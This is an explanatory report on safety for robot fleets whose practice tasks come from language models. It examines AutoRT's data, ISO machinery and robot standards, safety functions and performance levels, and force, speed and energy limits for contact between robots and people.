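# Safety guardrails for robots that learn from tasks proposed by language models

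## Robots that practise tasks a language model proposes

Robots that learn from data need records of what a robot's camera saw, how its joints moved and whether its attempt at a task worked. Some research groups gather these records by sending robots into ordinary rooms and letting a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which answers written prompts with more text) suggest what each robot should try. Software stores each attempt, and engineers later use it to train the robot's control program. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes the main documented case, a system of the same name that Google DeepMind ran in four office buildings where people and robots moved freely through the same spaces.

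Unlike the engineers of a welding robot, AutoRT's engineers could not list in advance everything their robots would do, because the system generated each task only after a robot had looked at the room. They could still set operational limits beforehand on what a robot may do, where, how fast, near whom and under what supervision.

### Why people are the bottleneck

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable archive of robot movement exists. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, points out that robot data comes from thousands of physical interactions, which people have to collect and review.

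The most direct way to collect robot training data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely or from beside it. Google trained RT-1, an early learned control program for mobile robots, on 130,000 demonstrations. A review of the field, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), reports that RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on tasks it had seen in training and 76% on tasks it had not. But each robot needs its own operator for the whole of every demonstration, and *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes teleoperation as costly and hard to scale.

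Robots can instead try tasks by themselves and record the results. In QT-Opt, an earlier Google project, seven arms made more than 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours, according to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026). Grasping suits this method unusually well because the arm either holds something or it doesn't, and dropping the object sets up the next attempt. Most household tasks are harder to automate this way. When a robot practises tidying a shelf, for example, someone has to judge whether the shelf is tidy and then untidy it again. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) lists resets and success detection among the major remaining burdens, and adds that for some tasks a few human demonstrations help more than many autonomous attempts.

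Autonomous episodes take little human effort to collect, but each one is of limited value for training. They are useful because they reach situations nobody thought to demonstrate. AutoRT pursued this goal and measured its success by the diversity of the data.

### The AutoRT loop

Each AutoRT robot had a wheeled base, one arm with seven joints and a camera on its head. Engineers gave it the boundary of the area it had to stay inside, but no information about the objects there. Moving the robots to a new building took about a day and required changing little besides that boundary.

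A round began with the robot finding something to work on. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, had already mapped the building by turning each object it detected into a vector, a list of numbers that puts things with similar meanings close together. To choose a destination, the software compared each object's vector φ_i with a reference vector φ_q, the average for about seventy familiar object names, and rescaled the match to run from 0 to 1:

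score_i = (φ_i·φ_q − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the weakest and strongest matches on the map. The software then chose a destination at random, with probability proportional to its score. This was meant to steer robots towards easy objects such as cups, cans and sponges, but the list of names also contains "socket" and "human". One name in seventy has little effect on an average, so these entries probably changed little in practice. A safety review should still catch them, and they are in the navigation settings, separate from any rules about tasks.

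Once the robot stood in front of a table or counter, a vision-language model described the camera image in writing and named five objects in view. Later decisions relied on this text. The language model that proposed tasks never received the image, so mistakes in the description carried through. For example, if the description left out a pair of scissors, they could not trigger a rule about sharp objects. Ahn and colleagues list objects the model invented, unfamiliar surroundings and motion blur as sources of failure.

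In robotics, a policy is the program, written or learned, that turns what a robot senses into movements. For each episode, AutoRT also selected at random who or what would move the robot: a picking routine that engineers had scripted by hand, a learned policy named RT-2, or a human teleoperator. The odds depended on staffing, so if one person was watching three robots, AutoRT chose teleoperation less than a third of the time. RT-2 is a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers further trained a vision-language model until it could output movements in the same way as it output words.

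The control method was drawn before the task was proposed, and the prompt to the language model depended on it. For a scripted pick, the model was told to propose three tasks, each consisting of the word "pick" and an object. For RT-2, it was told to propose ten, built from a few patterns such as moving one object near another or opening a drawer. For teleoperation, it was also told to propose ten, but these had to be complex, creative and dexterous, not boring, and the prompt included putting a key into a lock as the example.

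A language model proposed tasks under a list of written rules. Another call to a language model then filtered the proposals, assigning each to one of the available policies or rejecting it with a reason, though it let some unsuitable tasks through. The software picked one of the remaining tasks at random, and the robot or its driver attempted it.

Ahn and colleagues compared tasks proposed by a language model with tasks made by pairing random verbs with visible objects, using five scenes and 75 tasks per method. Only 52% of the random pairings, which included tasks such as "open keyboard", were physically possible. For the language model's proposals, the figure was 83%, or 77% when the prompt also set a theme such as gardening.

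After each attempt, the software scored the episode for novelty by comparing its images with 1,000 clusters of earlier data. Episodes further from the nearest cluster scored higher. The robot then began again, sometimes after a supervisor had reset the scene. The language model proposed tasks only for what a robot could see, so staff widened the range of tasks by scattering toys, soda cans and other objects around the rooms and swapping them daily. In a pilot study, the robots spoke their novelty scores aloud and supervisors rearranged the furniture to raise them, leaving tables askew, recycling bins overturned and objects on top of chairs. Rewarding novelty in this way steers robots towards scenes that nobody has assessed.

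### What the 77,000 episodes consisted of

Over seven months the team used 53 robots, with more than twenty running at once at the peak, and collected about 77,000 episodes covering over 6,650 different instructions. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), gives the number of robots as 52.

| What moved the robot | Episodes | Share of total | Success rate |
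|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pick | 73,293 | 94.8% | 21% |
| Person (teleoperation) | 3,060 | 4.0% | 82% |
| RT-2 (learned policy) | 936 | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Roughly nineteen episodes in twenty were scripted picks, in which the language model supplied only the name of an object and a hand-written routine produced much the same movement every time. Human operators performed the more inventive tasks and checked each one before starting. A learned policy attempted tasks proposed by a language model only in the 936 RT-2 episodes, and it succeeded in about 44 of them. The team ran RT-2 less often because the rooms differed too much from its training data.

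The AutoRT record in this table is limited evidence that such fleets are safe. The announcement describes the robots as operating safely but gives no count of contacts, stops or near misses. Even if nobody was injured in n independent episodes, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper bound on the true injury rate at 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is about one injury in 26,000 episodes for the whole record, and one in 312 for the RT-2 episodes alone. AutoRT averaged about 360 episodes a day, so a fleet that ran entirely on the learned policy could injure a person almost every day and still be consistent with this evidence. Nothing suggests that the real rate was anywhere near this bound, but 936 episodes can rule out little, particularly when a supervisor was watching and staff had already cleared away dangerous objects.

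The data was somewhat useful for training. When the team added it to RT-1's training, successes at picking objects from unfamiliar heights rose from 0 to 3 in 24 attempts, and successes at wiping rose from 1 to 3 in 10. When the team added only the teleoperated episodes, the gain in picking disappeared. This suggests that the scripted episodes helped, though three successes are weak evidence.

### A risk assessment without a task

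Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. Harm is injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a blade, a hot liquid or a moving arm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A full kettle is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on whether a robot is about to lift it, how firmly the gripper holds it, and who is sitting nearby.

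A risk assessment for an industrial robot begins with a known task. The assessor writes down what the robot will do, which tools and parts it will use, and who may come near it. She then identifies the hazards of each step, estimates the risks and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. Without a description of the task, she cannot identify the hazards, estimate the risks or choose the protection.

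A language model can propose a task with hazards that the original request did not suggest. In AutoRT's test of themed prompts, one prompt asked how the robot would clean up a mess, and one proposal was to unplug a cable from the electronics on the desk and coil it neatly. This is a sensible answer, but it adds electrical work that nobody had asked for. The proposal had not yet reached the filter, which might well have rejected it, but no assessor working from the original request would have listed electricity as a hazard.

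Assessing all 6,650 instructions after the fact would not be enough either, because an instruction's safety can depend on the scene. "Take the cup off the table", another AutoRT proposal, is harmless if the cup is empty, but following it could scald someone leaning over the table if the cup holds fresh coffee.

An assessor could allow robots to attempt only tasks that someone has examined, but this would remove much of the variety that made the fleet worth running. She could also leave the list of tasks open and limit how the robot acts during any task, by capping force, keeping it inside an area and keeping a person in view. AutoRT relied mainly on limits of this kind, together with written rules that narrowed the choice of tasks. Such limits still apply to a task that nobody foresaw, but they are the same whatever objects the robot handles, so a slow, gentle arm can still set a soft toy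 down on a hot stove. Avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean in context is called semantic safety, and it needs other protection.

### Planner and action model in 2026

AutoRT's language model proposed a task but took no part in carrying it out, whereas newer systems keep a model involved throughout. Google DeepMind released one such system, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, plans the steps of a task, passes them to a vision-language-action model and tracks progress until the task is done. The reasoning model outputs only text, according to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The action model produces the robot's movements, and the model card for the version that runs on the robot itself (Google DeepMind,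 2026) lists text, images and the robot's sense of its own joints as inputs, and numerical actions as outputs. Many humanoid robots now combine two models in this way, according to *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation, gives the example of a user who asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With permission, the reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, decides which clothes are suitable, and instructs the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model splits this into movements of a few seconds each. Unlike in AutoRT, a person set the goal, but the reasoning model wrote the instruction that moved the arm. The assessor therefore has to deal with unknown steps rather than unknown goals.

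*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a more flexible version of AutoRT's menu of policies, in which developers can register action models and navigation software as tools for the reasoning model to call. Google also tested the model with a person driving the robot remotely. Judging when a step is finished remains difficult. ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands of progress with 57.4% accuracy, which is better than it sounds because placing a frame in a neighbouring band counts as an error. It identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring hot coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, which could be long enough to cause a spill.

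The robots have changed as well. Gemini Robotics 2 can control a walking humanoid, including a five-fingered hand, through tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. An assessor can learn very little about such a robot from a record made up mostly of scripted picks by one-armed robots. Google DeepMind's terms forbid using the reasoning model for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

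### Practice since AutoRT

Robots now improve from their own attempts far more than AutoRT's did, but the projects with the largest fleets have kept to fixed lists of tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight set tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and trained one shared policy on the experience until its success rate averaged 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports up to 96 robots on five set tasks, with success rates between 93.3% and 99.2%. After an initial phase with human experts, the robots learned from recordings of their own successes, using their failures to select which successes to train on. Operators no longer had to control the robots, but they still marked every episode as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

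In some systems a model picks the practice tasks, usually within tight bounds. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, gave a tabletop arm a library of eight tasks in pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that finishing one task sets up another. A vision-language model checks which tasks the current scene allows. The software then favours the ones the robot does badly, giving each feasible task the weight

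w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small floor that keeps mastered tasks in rotation. Average success across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 episodes, people had to step in 30 times, 21 of them because a dropped object had landed badly.

This rule matters for safety because it makes the robot practise the tasks it fails at more often. If one feasible task has a success rate of 90% and another has 40%, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the robot attempts the weaker task six times out of seven. It then fails in about 53% of episodes, compared with 35% under an even split. The excess shrinks as the robot learns. A failure on this table means a dropped cube, but in an office kitchen it could mean a dropped glass, which is a reason to be careful about where robots practise.

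One safeguard is to have the robot practise in simulation first. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a system that creates its own practice tasks in a simulator, then uses the resulting skills on a real robot. Its success rate on 22 tasks rose from 28.6% after one round of practice to 95.0% after fifteen. *GUILD* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose new training tasks, based on a ranking of how much earlier tasks helped with a target task. The new tasks are restricted to the objects and locations available in each training scene.

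Other projects address the resets that required people to stay with the robots. *RADAR* (2026) has a vision-language model plan each task together with the steps that reverse it. In *RoboClaw* (2026), the planning model runs data collection through pairs of actions that reset the scene, and it writes the action model's instruction when it calls that model. Each time a robot resets the scene by itself, a person has one less occasion to look at it.

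Fang and colleagues kept their library fixed so that every instruction stayed within what the action model could do. For future work, they propose a robot that discovers new tasks to practise while its underlying skills also grow. Such a robot would have an open list of tasks, as AutoRT did, but its policy would change over time.

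## What industrial standards mean by a safety function

The method engineers use to make factory robots acceptably safe begins with a written statement of what the machine is for, so it is poorly suited to a robot that finds its own tasks. The method comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), known as ISO 12100, covers machines of every kind, and standards for particular machines build on it.

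### From intended use to acceptable risk

The method has five steps. The designer first sets the limits of the machine, meaning what people will use it for, how much space it needs and how long it should last. She then identifies the hazards, estimates their risks, decides which risks are too high and reduces those. A remedy can create a new hazard (a fence keeps people away from a robot arm but can also trap someone inside), so she may have to repeat the steps several times. ISO tells her to assume that any hazard will eventually hurt someone if nobody addresses it.

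The first step relies on two defined terms. Intended use is use that follows the instructions supplied with the machine. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can cause, such as reaching past a guard to free a jammed part. Both definitions assume that a person decides what the machine does. If a language model suggests that a robot cut paper with scissors, that use is neither in the instructions nor the result of human behaviour. A sensible assessor would still consider it, but would have to go beyond the definitions to do so.

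When a risk is too high, the designer tries remedies in a fixed order. Suppose a robot arm trims plastic parts with an exposed blade. The designer first tries to remove the hazard by changing the design, for example by moulding the parts so that they need no trimming. If that isn't possible, she adds a fence, or a sensor that stops the arm when someone approaches. Warnings, instructions and training come last, for whatever risk remains. The later remedies depend on more things going right. A fence stops protecting people if somebody props the gate open, and a warning sign works only if people read it and comply. For similar reasons, ISO prefers protection built in by the designer to measures added later by the user, such as working procedures, supervision and protective clothing.

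### Clearing unsafe objects from the room

Ahn and colleagues explain that during AutoRT's regular operation, staff removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle, in addition to telling the language model to leave such objects alone.

Clearing hazards from a room has the same effect as the measures at the top of ISO's order, because it removes the hazard. But it is a working procedure rather than a design measure, because staff have to keep doing it. AutoRT's robots worked in kitchens and cafeterias as well as offices, and a cleared kitchen stays clear only until someone leaves a knife out.

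Unlike the written rules, clearing works even when the scene description is wrong, because a robot can't pick up scissors that aren't there. The rules are hard to place in ISO's order. They most resemble the last resort, information for the user, except that a language model reads them instead of a worker.

Staff can't clear away some hazards, such as wall sockets or a coffee machine, and one of AutoRT's deliberately difficult test scenes contained a fire extinguisher. With no safety rules in its prompt, the task filter approved moving the extinguisher to the floor. With the rules, it rightly rejected the task, but because the extinguisher was too heavy rather than because of fire safety. Clearing away hazards also misses objects that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as a full mug that a robot places on a power strip.

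Training a robot only in cleared rooms also leaves a gap in its training data, because the robot gets no practice near knives and may encounter many of them in the first home kitchen it enters.

### Functions whose failure matters at once

ISO defines a safety function as a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. AutoRT's robots paused when the force on their joints passed a threshold. This pause is a safety function because, if it stopped working unnoticed, the next person an arm pressed against a counter would be in more danger. AutoRT's novelty scoring is not a safety function, because its failure would only lead the team to collect less novel data.

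AutoRT's task filter seems to meet the definition of a safety function, since the risk would rise at once if it began accepting every task. But ISO defines failure as the end of an item's ability to do its job, and adds that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software, which makes the filter hard to classify. Software doesn't wear out, and a language model that accepts a dangerous task today may be working exactly as it did yesterday, when it rejected a different one. There is therefore no worn part to replace and no service record from which to predict the next mistake.

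A safety function also has to be reliable. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13849-1, 2023) grades reliability in five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave people unprotected. The ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and IDEC, another supplier of control equipment, gives the same range for level a. The last column applies these ranges to 20 robots that each run 2,000 hours a year, roughly one working shift.

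| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected failures per year, 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 to 4 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 to 0.4 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.004 to 0.04 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 to 0.004 |

For level d, the upper end of the range gives

20 robots × 2,000 hours × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour = 0.04 failures per year

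A fleet whose force pause meets level d should therefore lose that function less than once in 25 years on average. Earlier editions of the standard called the hourly figure a probability. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the 2023 edition calls it an average frequency, with no technical change. The new name makes it clearer why one can multiply the figure by hours.

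Engineers can't realistically establish such a figure by watching robots. A fleet would have to run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such failures is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, according to the rule of thumb used to bound AutoRT's injury rate. Twenty robots would need 75 years to run that many hours.

Engineers instead calculate the figure from data on how long each component runs before it fails dangerously, how many faults the system detects by itself, and whether one event could disable two components at once. One common kind of calculation assumes that failure rates stay constant. In a draft guide to these methods, ISO leaves users to verify that this assumption suits their equipment.

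A learned policy has no equivalent component data, which is one reason to put a conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers this arrangement.

### What 0.04 failures a year leaves out

The figure counts the times when the protection is missing, not injuries. The force pause can fail in an empty room and hurt nobody. A robot can also spill a hot drink on someone without touching them, causing an injury even though the force pause is working perfectly.

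It also describes only one safety function, and a robot has several. If each robot in the same fleet had 20 safety functions that only just met level d, the fleet could have up to 0.8 dangerous failures a year on average, or four every five years.

The performance level also excludes everything outside the safety-related part of the control system. AutoRT's learned policy failed in nearly all its attempts, but those failures would not affect the performance level of the force pause. This exclusion makes sense if the pause protects people whatever the policy does, but it is a serious omission when the danger comes from the choice of task or object.

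A high performance level can't make up for a badly chosen limit. If an engineer sets the force threshold too high, the arm will stop too late even when the safety function works as designed. ISO assigns the level for "foreseeable conditions", so someone first has to identify what those conditions are. Ahn and colleagues list the force pause among their guardrails but don't give its threshold or performance level.

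The level a safety function needs depends on the risk it has to reduce, which depends on the task. Two assessors can reach different answers, and ISO acknowledges that results vary to some degree with every method of estimating risk because the criteria are subjective.

### What changed in 2025

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the system somebody builds with it. ISO published new editions of both in 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

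Much of the revision spells out what careful readers had inferred. Roberta Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, writes that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions and that the new one requires more than 20. She led the group that wrote the revision and works for Universal Robots, a manufacturer, so she has reason to present it favourably. But she concedes that every robot maker, including her employer, now has gaps to close.

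The most important change for a fleet like AutoRT is that Part 2, published as ISO's *Robotics* (2025), shifts the emphasis of what engineers approve from the robot system, which is the arm with its gripper and sensors, to the robot application. An application also includes the workpieces, the task program, and the equipment that supports the intended tasks. The same arm could carry a harmful load or a harmless one. ISO explains the shift by noting that a small load such as a hot metal bolt can be harmful, while a large one such as a box of paper tissues is harmless.

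ISO applied this reasoning to robots that share space with people. Manufacturers often sell lighter arms as "collaborative robots", but ISO deliberately avoids that term in Part 2 because, ISO says, only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. A buyer therefore can't treat the label "collaborative" as evidence that a particular use is safe. Most of the requirements for collaborative applications used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, but ISO has now moved them into the main standard.

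Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. Before the revision, every industrial robot had to meet the same requirements regardless of size, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy. Jacek Taczała, a robot product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for Class I as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second, about a quarter of a slow walking pace. A robot that exceeds any of these limits belongs to Class II and must meet stricter requirements. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new edition also specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot. The classes save effort on weak machines, but none of the three limits depends on what the gripper holds.

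Both parts now include cybersecurity requirements as far as these affect safety. An intruder who raises the force threshold defeats the safety function without breaking any component, so calculations based on component failures would not reveal it.

AutoRT would fall partly outside the new standard. ISO counts an arm on a mobile platform as an industrial robot, but Part 2 does not cover hazards from the platform's driving. It also excludes places that the public can enter, which could rule out an office cafeteria with visitors. Where Part 2 does apply, research groups are not exempt when they build their own systems. Nelson Shea stresses that it covers the work of integrating a robot no matter who does it, including users who buy the equipment and assemble it themselves. In Europe, national standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards, according to BSI's *Robotics*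 (2025).

### The same arm, first with a sponge and then with scissors

Suppose an assessor has approved an arm for wiping an office table with a sponge. She considered that the arm could bump into someone, trap a hand between the gripper and the table, or knock a cup to the floor. She chose a low speed and a force pause that meets level d. The next day, a language model detects scissors on the same table and proposes carrying them to a drawer.

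Both tasks are realistic. Ahn and colleagues tested wiping with instructions such as "wipe the desk with the sponge". In one of the difficult scenes, the model proposed cutting paper with scissors. Without the written rules, the filter passed this task to a human operator, but with them it rejected the task because scissors are sharp.

If the filter misses the scissors and the arm picks them up, the force pause is as reliable as before, and its performance level is still d. But the scissors concentrate the same force on a much smaller area. If the arm pushes with 50 newtons through a sponge that covers 50 square centimetres, the pressure is 1 newton per square centimetre. The pressure is 5,000 newtons per square centimetre if it pushes equally hard through a scissor tip of one square millimetre. A pause that prevents bruises during wiping could therefore work exactly as specified and still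 allow a deep wound.

Under the 2025 standard, the approval for wiping does not cover the second task, because the workpiece and the task program have changed. The assessor would have to add cutting to her list of hazards and reconsider how reliable each safety function must be, since the possible injury is now more severe. She might require the robot to hold the scissors closed with the points inside the gripper, and to keep farther from people.

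She could also make the second task impossible by replacing the gripper with a sponge bolted to the arm. The robot then could not carry scissors, whatever a language model proposed. ISO puts this kind of remedy first, but it would leave a general-purpose robot able only to wipe. Clearing the scissors away keeps the gripper useful but depends on staff noticing them. A rule in the prompt keeps the robot most flexible but depends on a model recognising the scissors and following the rule.

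### Can "any task a model proposes" be an intended use?

A fleet operator might try to avoid repeated assessments by writing in the manual that the robot is intended for any task its language model proposes. Every proposed task, including carrying scissors, would then fall within the robot's intended use.

This sentence sets no limit, although setting limits is the first step of the method. Its meaning also changes when the operator installs a new language model or rewrites the prompt, because the robot starts receiving different tasks. The manual stays the same, and nothing prompts a new assessment.

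According to the abstract in AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery* (2021), ISO's guidance on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, similarly covers learning systems designed to act within specific limits, but not those designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects.

The operator can reply that intended uses have always covered more than anyone could list. A manufacturer can sell a drill for making holes in wood without listing every piece of wood, and ISO defines an industrial robot as reprogrammable and multipurpose. The assessor needs a boundary on the permitted tasks. She could approve moving any object that weighs under 500 grams, has no blade, and is neither hot nor connected to the mains, inside a marked area with only adult staff present. She would then assess the worst task the boundary allows. That assessment would apply whether a person or a model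 proposed the task, and a new model would not change the boundary.

This answer is good and fits ISO's guidance on learning within limits, but it is weak on combinations of objects. AutoRT's staff scattered objects from a stock of more than 100, and even 100 objects form 4,950 pairs. Nobody will examine every pair, so the assessor has to set the boundary tightly enough that no two permitted objects become dangerous together, which reduces variety.

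ISO is still working out how to treat machines whose behaviour changes. Its draft revision of ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2024), adds a reference to the evolving behaviour of AI. The draft places this reference in the part of hazard identification where the 2010 edition gives examples of malfunctions, although a robot that learns a new skill may be doing exactly what its designers wanted. A later draft failed a vote, and the working group has agreed to prepare another, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*.

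A robot's intended use can be any task within set limits, provided that something other than the model proposing the tasks enforces those limits. Without limits, "any task a model proposes" is too open to be an intended use. Limits on weight and area are easy to enforce this way, because a weak gripper can't lift a heavy object and a fence keeps the robot inside its area whatever the model proposes. A ban on blades and hot liquids is harder to enforce, because something has to recognise them first. AutoRT relied on staff to clear them away and on its models to obey written rules, so this limit was only as reliable as the staff's attention and the models' judgement.

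## Limits on force, speed and distance

A robot's control system does not need to recognise objects to limit how hard an arm pushes, how fast it moves or how close it comes to people. These limits differ in what the robot has to measure and when they take effect.

| Limit | What the robot has to measure | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-force threshold | The load on its joints | After contact |
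| Power and force limiting | Its own speed | Before contact, so that a collision is tolerable |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The distance to the nearest person | Before contact, so that the robot stops before it reaches anyone |
| Permitted area | Its own position | At all times, whether or not anyone is near |

AutoRT set a joint-force threshold and a permitted area for its robots. Ahn and colleagues list no speed cap based on injury data and no automatic distance monitoring. Instead, a supervisor had to keep the robots in sight unless a barrier surrounded the workspace.

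### The joint-force threshold

When an arm presses against something, the load on its joints rises, and this triggered AutoRT's force pause. The method needs no camera and works whatever the obstacle is. But joint load measures the force on a person only indirectly, because the turning force on a joint equals the contact force multiplied by the distance from the joint to the point of contact.

Suppose the controller pauses the arm when the torque at the shoulder joint reaches 40 newton-metres. If the gripper traps someone's hand 80 cm from the shoulder, the arm pauses at 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. If the upper part of the arm traps the hand 20 cm from the shoulder, the force can reach 200 newtons before the arm pauses. The object in the gripper also loads the joints, so the controller has to subtract its weight, and a wrong estimate for an unfamiliar object changes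 the force at which the arm pauses.

The pause also comes too late to soften a blow. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that arms that stop on detecting contact react too slowly to reduce the first peak of force by much. Their own arm took up to 100 milliseconds to react. The threshold is still worth having because it can end a sustained squeeze, although a paused arm may still trap a hand.

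### A speed limit from what the body tolerates

Power and force limiting permits contact but caps the arm's speed beforehand so that a collision stays below the pain threshold. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the cap from a simple collision model. The robot is a mass m_robot moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_human initially at rest, and a spring of stiffness k between them represents soft tissue.

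The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that shared speed is

v_shared = v × m_robot / (m_robot + m_human)

At this moment the tissue is under the greatest force. The two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision, and the difference works out as

energy lost = ½ μ v², where μ = 1/(1/m_human + 1/m_robot)

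The spring now holds this energy. A spring under force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two expressions equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within F:

v = F/√(μk)

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a maximum sustained force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The specification allows at least twice the force during the first half second of contact, which gives 280 newtons. With an assumed effective mass of 10 kg for the robot,

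μ = 1/(1/40 + 1/10) = 8 kg

v = 280/√(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

An arm of this kind may therefore approach someone's chest at about 0.63 metres per second, well below walking pace. In the same model, the force peaks (π/2)√(μ/k), or 28 milliseconds, after contact, so a pause that takes 100 milliseconds to begin is too late to reduce the peak. The pause is more useful for keeping the force under the lower limit of 140 newtons that applies from half a second after contact.

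If the person has her back against a wall, her chest cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_human as infinite in this case, which makes μ equal to the robot's mass and lowers the speed to 0.56 metres per second. They note that the specification does not make this adjustment.

The formula uses the robot's speed relative to the person, so someone who walks into a motionless arm at 1.6 metres per second exceeds the limit. Thumm and colleagues, like most researchers who use the method, assume that people do not actively move into a painful collision.

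The robot's effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. A nearly straight arm resists a push along its length much more than a push from the side. The specification uses a simpler rule that adds half the mass of the moving parts to the mass of the load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. Zanella and colleagues find this rule often too cautious, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and so permits too high a speed. An assessor can check the few postures the arm passes through in a scripted routine. A learned policy may put the arm in almost any posture, so the assessor has to assume the worst one or have the controller recalculate the mass continuously.

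### Where the pain and injury limits come from

These limits first appeared in ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps them unchanged. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new edition sets limits for 29 body regions. The edition also requires whoever builds an application to measure contact forces and pressures, so using the formula alone is no longer enough.

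Most of the pain data comes from a University of Mainz project that pressed slowly on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pressure became pain. Earlier recommendations from Germany's accident insurers added force levels with a low risk of minor injury. Both sources cover only slow, sustained pressure. The doubling for brief contact is based on other experiments, which found that tissue tolerates more force when the contact is brief.

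Pain is a useful limit because volunteers can report it before they suffer harm. For injury, robotics researchers first borrowed results from car-safety and other impact studies, which usually express severity as energy. Thumm and colleagues also use energy limits for robots, and add limits for tools with sharp edges. The table gives some of their values in joules (one joule lifts a 100-gram apple about a metre). A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg carries each amount of energy at the speed in brackets.

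| Body part | Blunt contact | Edge, person can recoil | Edge, person cannot recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J (0.31 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.27 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.06 m/s) |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J (0.51 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.27 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.06 m/s) |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J (0.55 m/s) | 0.2 J (0.20 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.06 m/s) |
| Chest | 1.6 J (0.57 m/s) | 0.2 J (0.20 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.06 m/s) |
| Face | 0.11 J (0.15 m/s) | 0.11 J (0.15 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.06 m/s) |

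The blunt limits come from the final draft of the 2025 standard. The chest value matches the worked example, since 280²/(2 × 25,000) is 1.57 joules. Most of the edge values come from experiments on skin damage, and Thumm and colleagues had to assume that human skin behaves like the skin of dewclaws, the small claws higher up some animals' legs. This assumption makes the edge values less certain than the blunt ones, but the difference between 1.6 and 0.02 joules is too large to be due to it.

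Contact below 0.25 metres per second can still exceed the energy limits in the table, although a popular mode in the draft standard, described by Thumm and colleagues, treats all such contact as safe. At 0.25 metres per second, a 10 kg arm carries 0.31 joules, nearly three times the limit for the face and about fifteen times the limit for an edge that traps someone.

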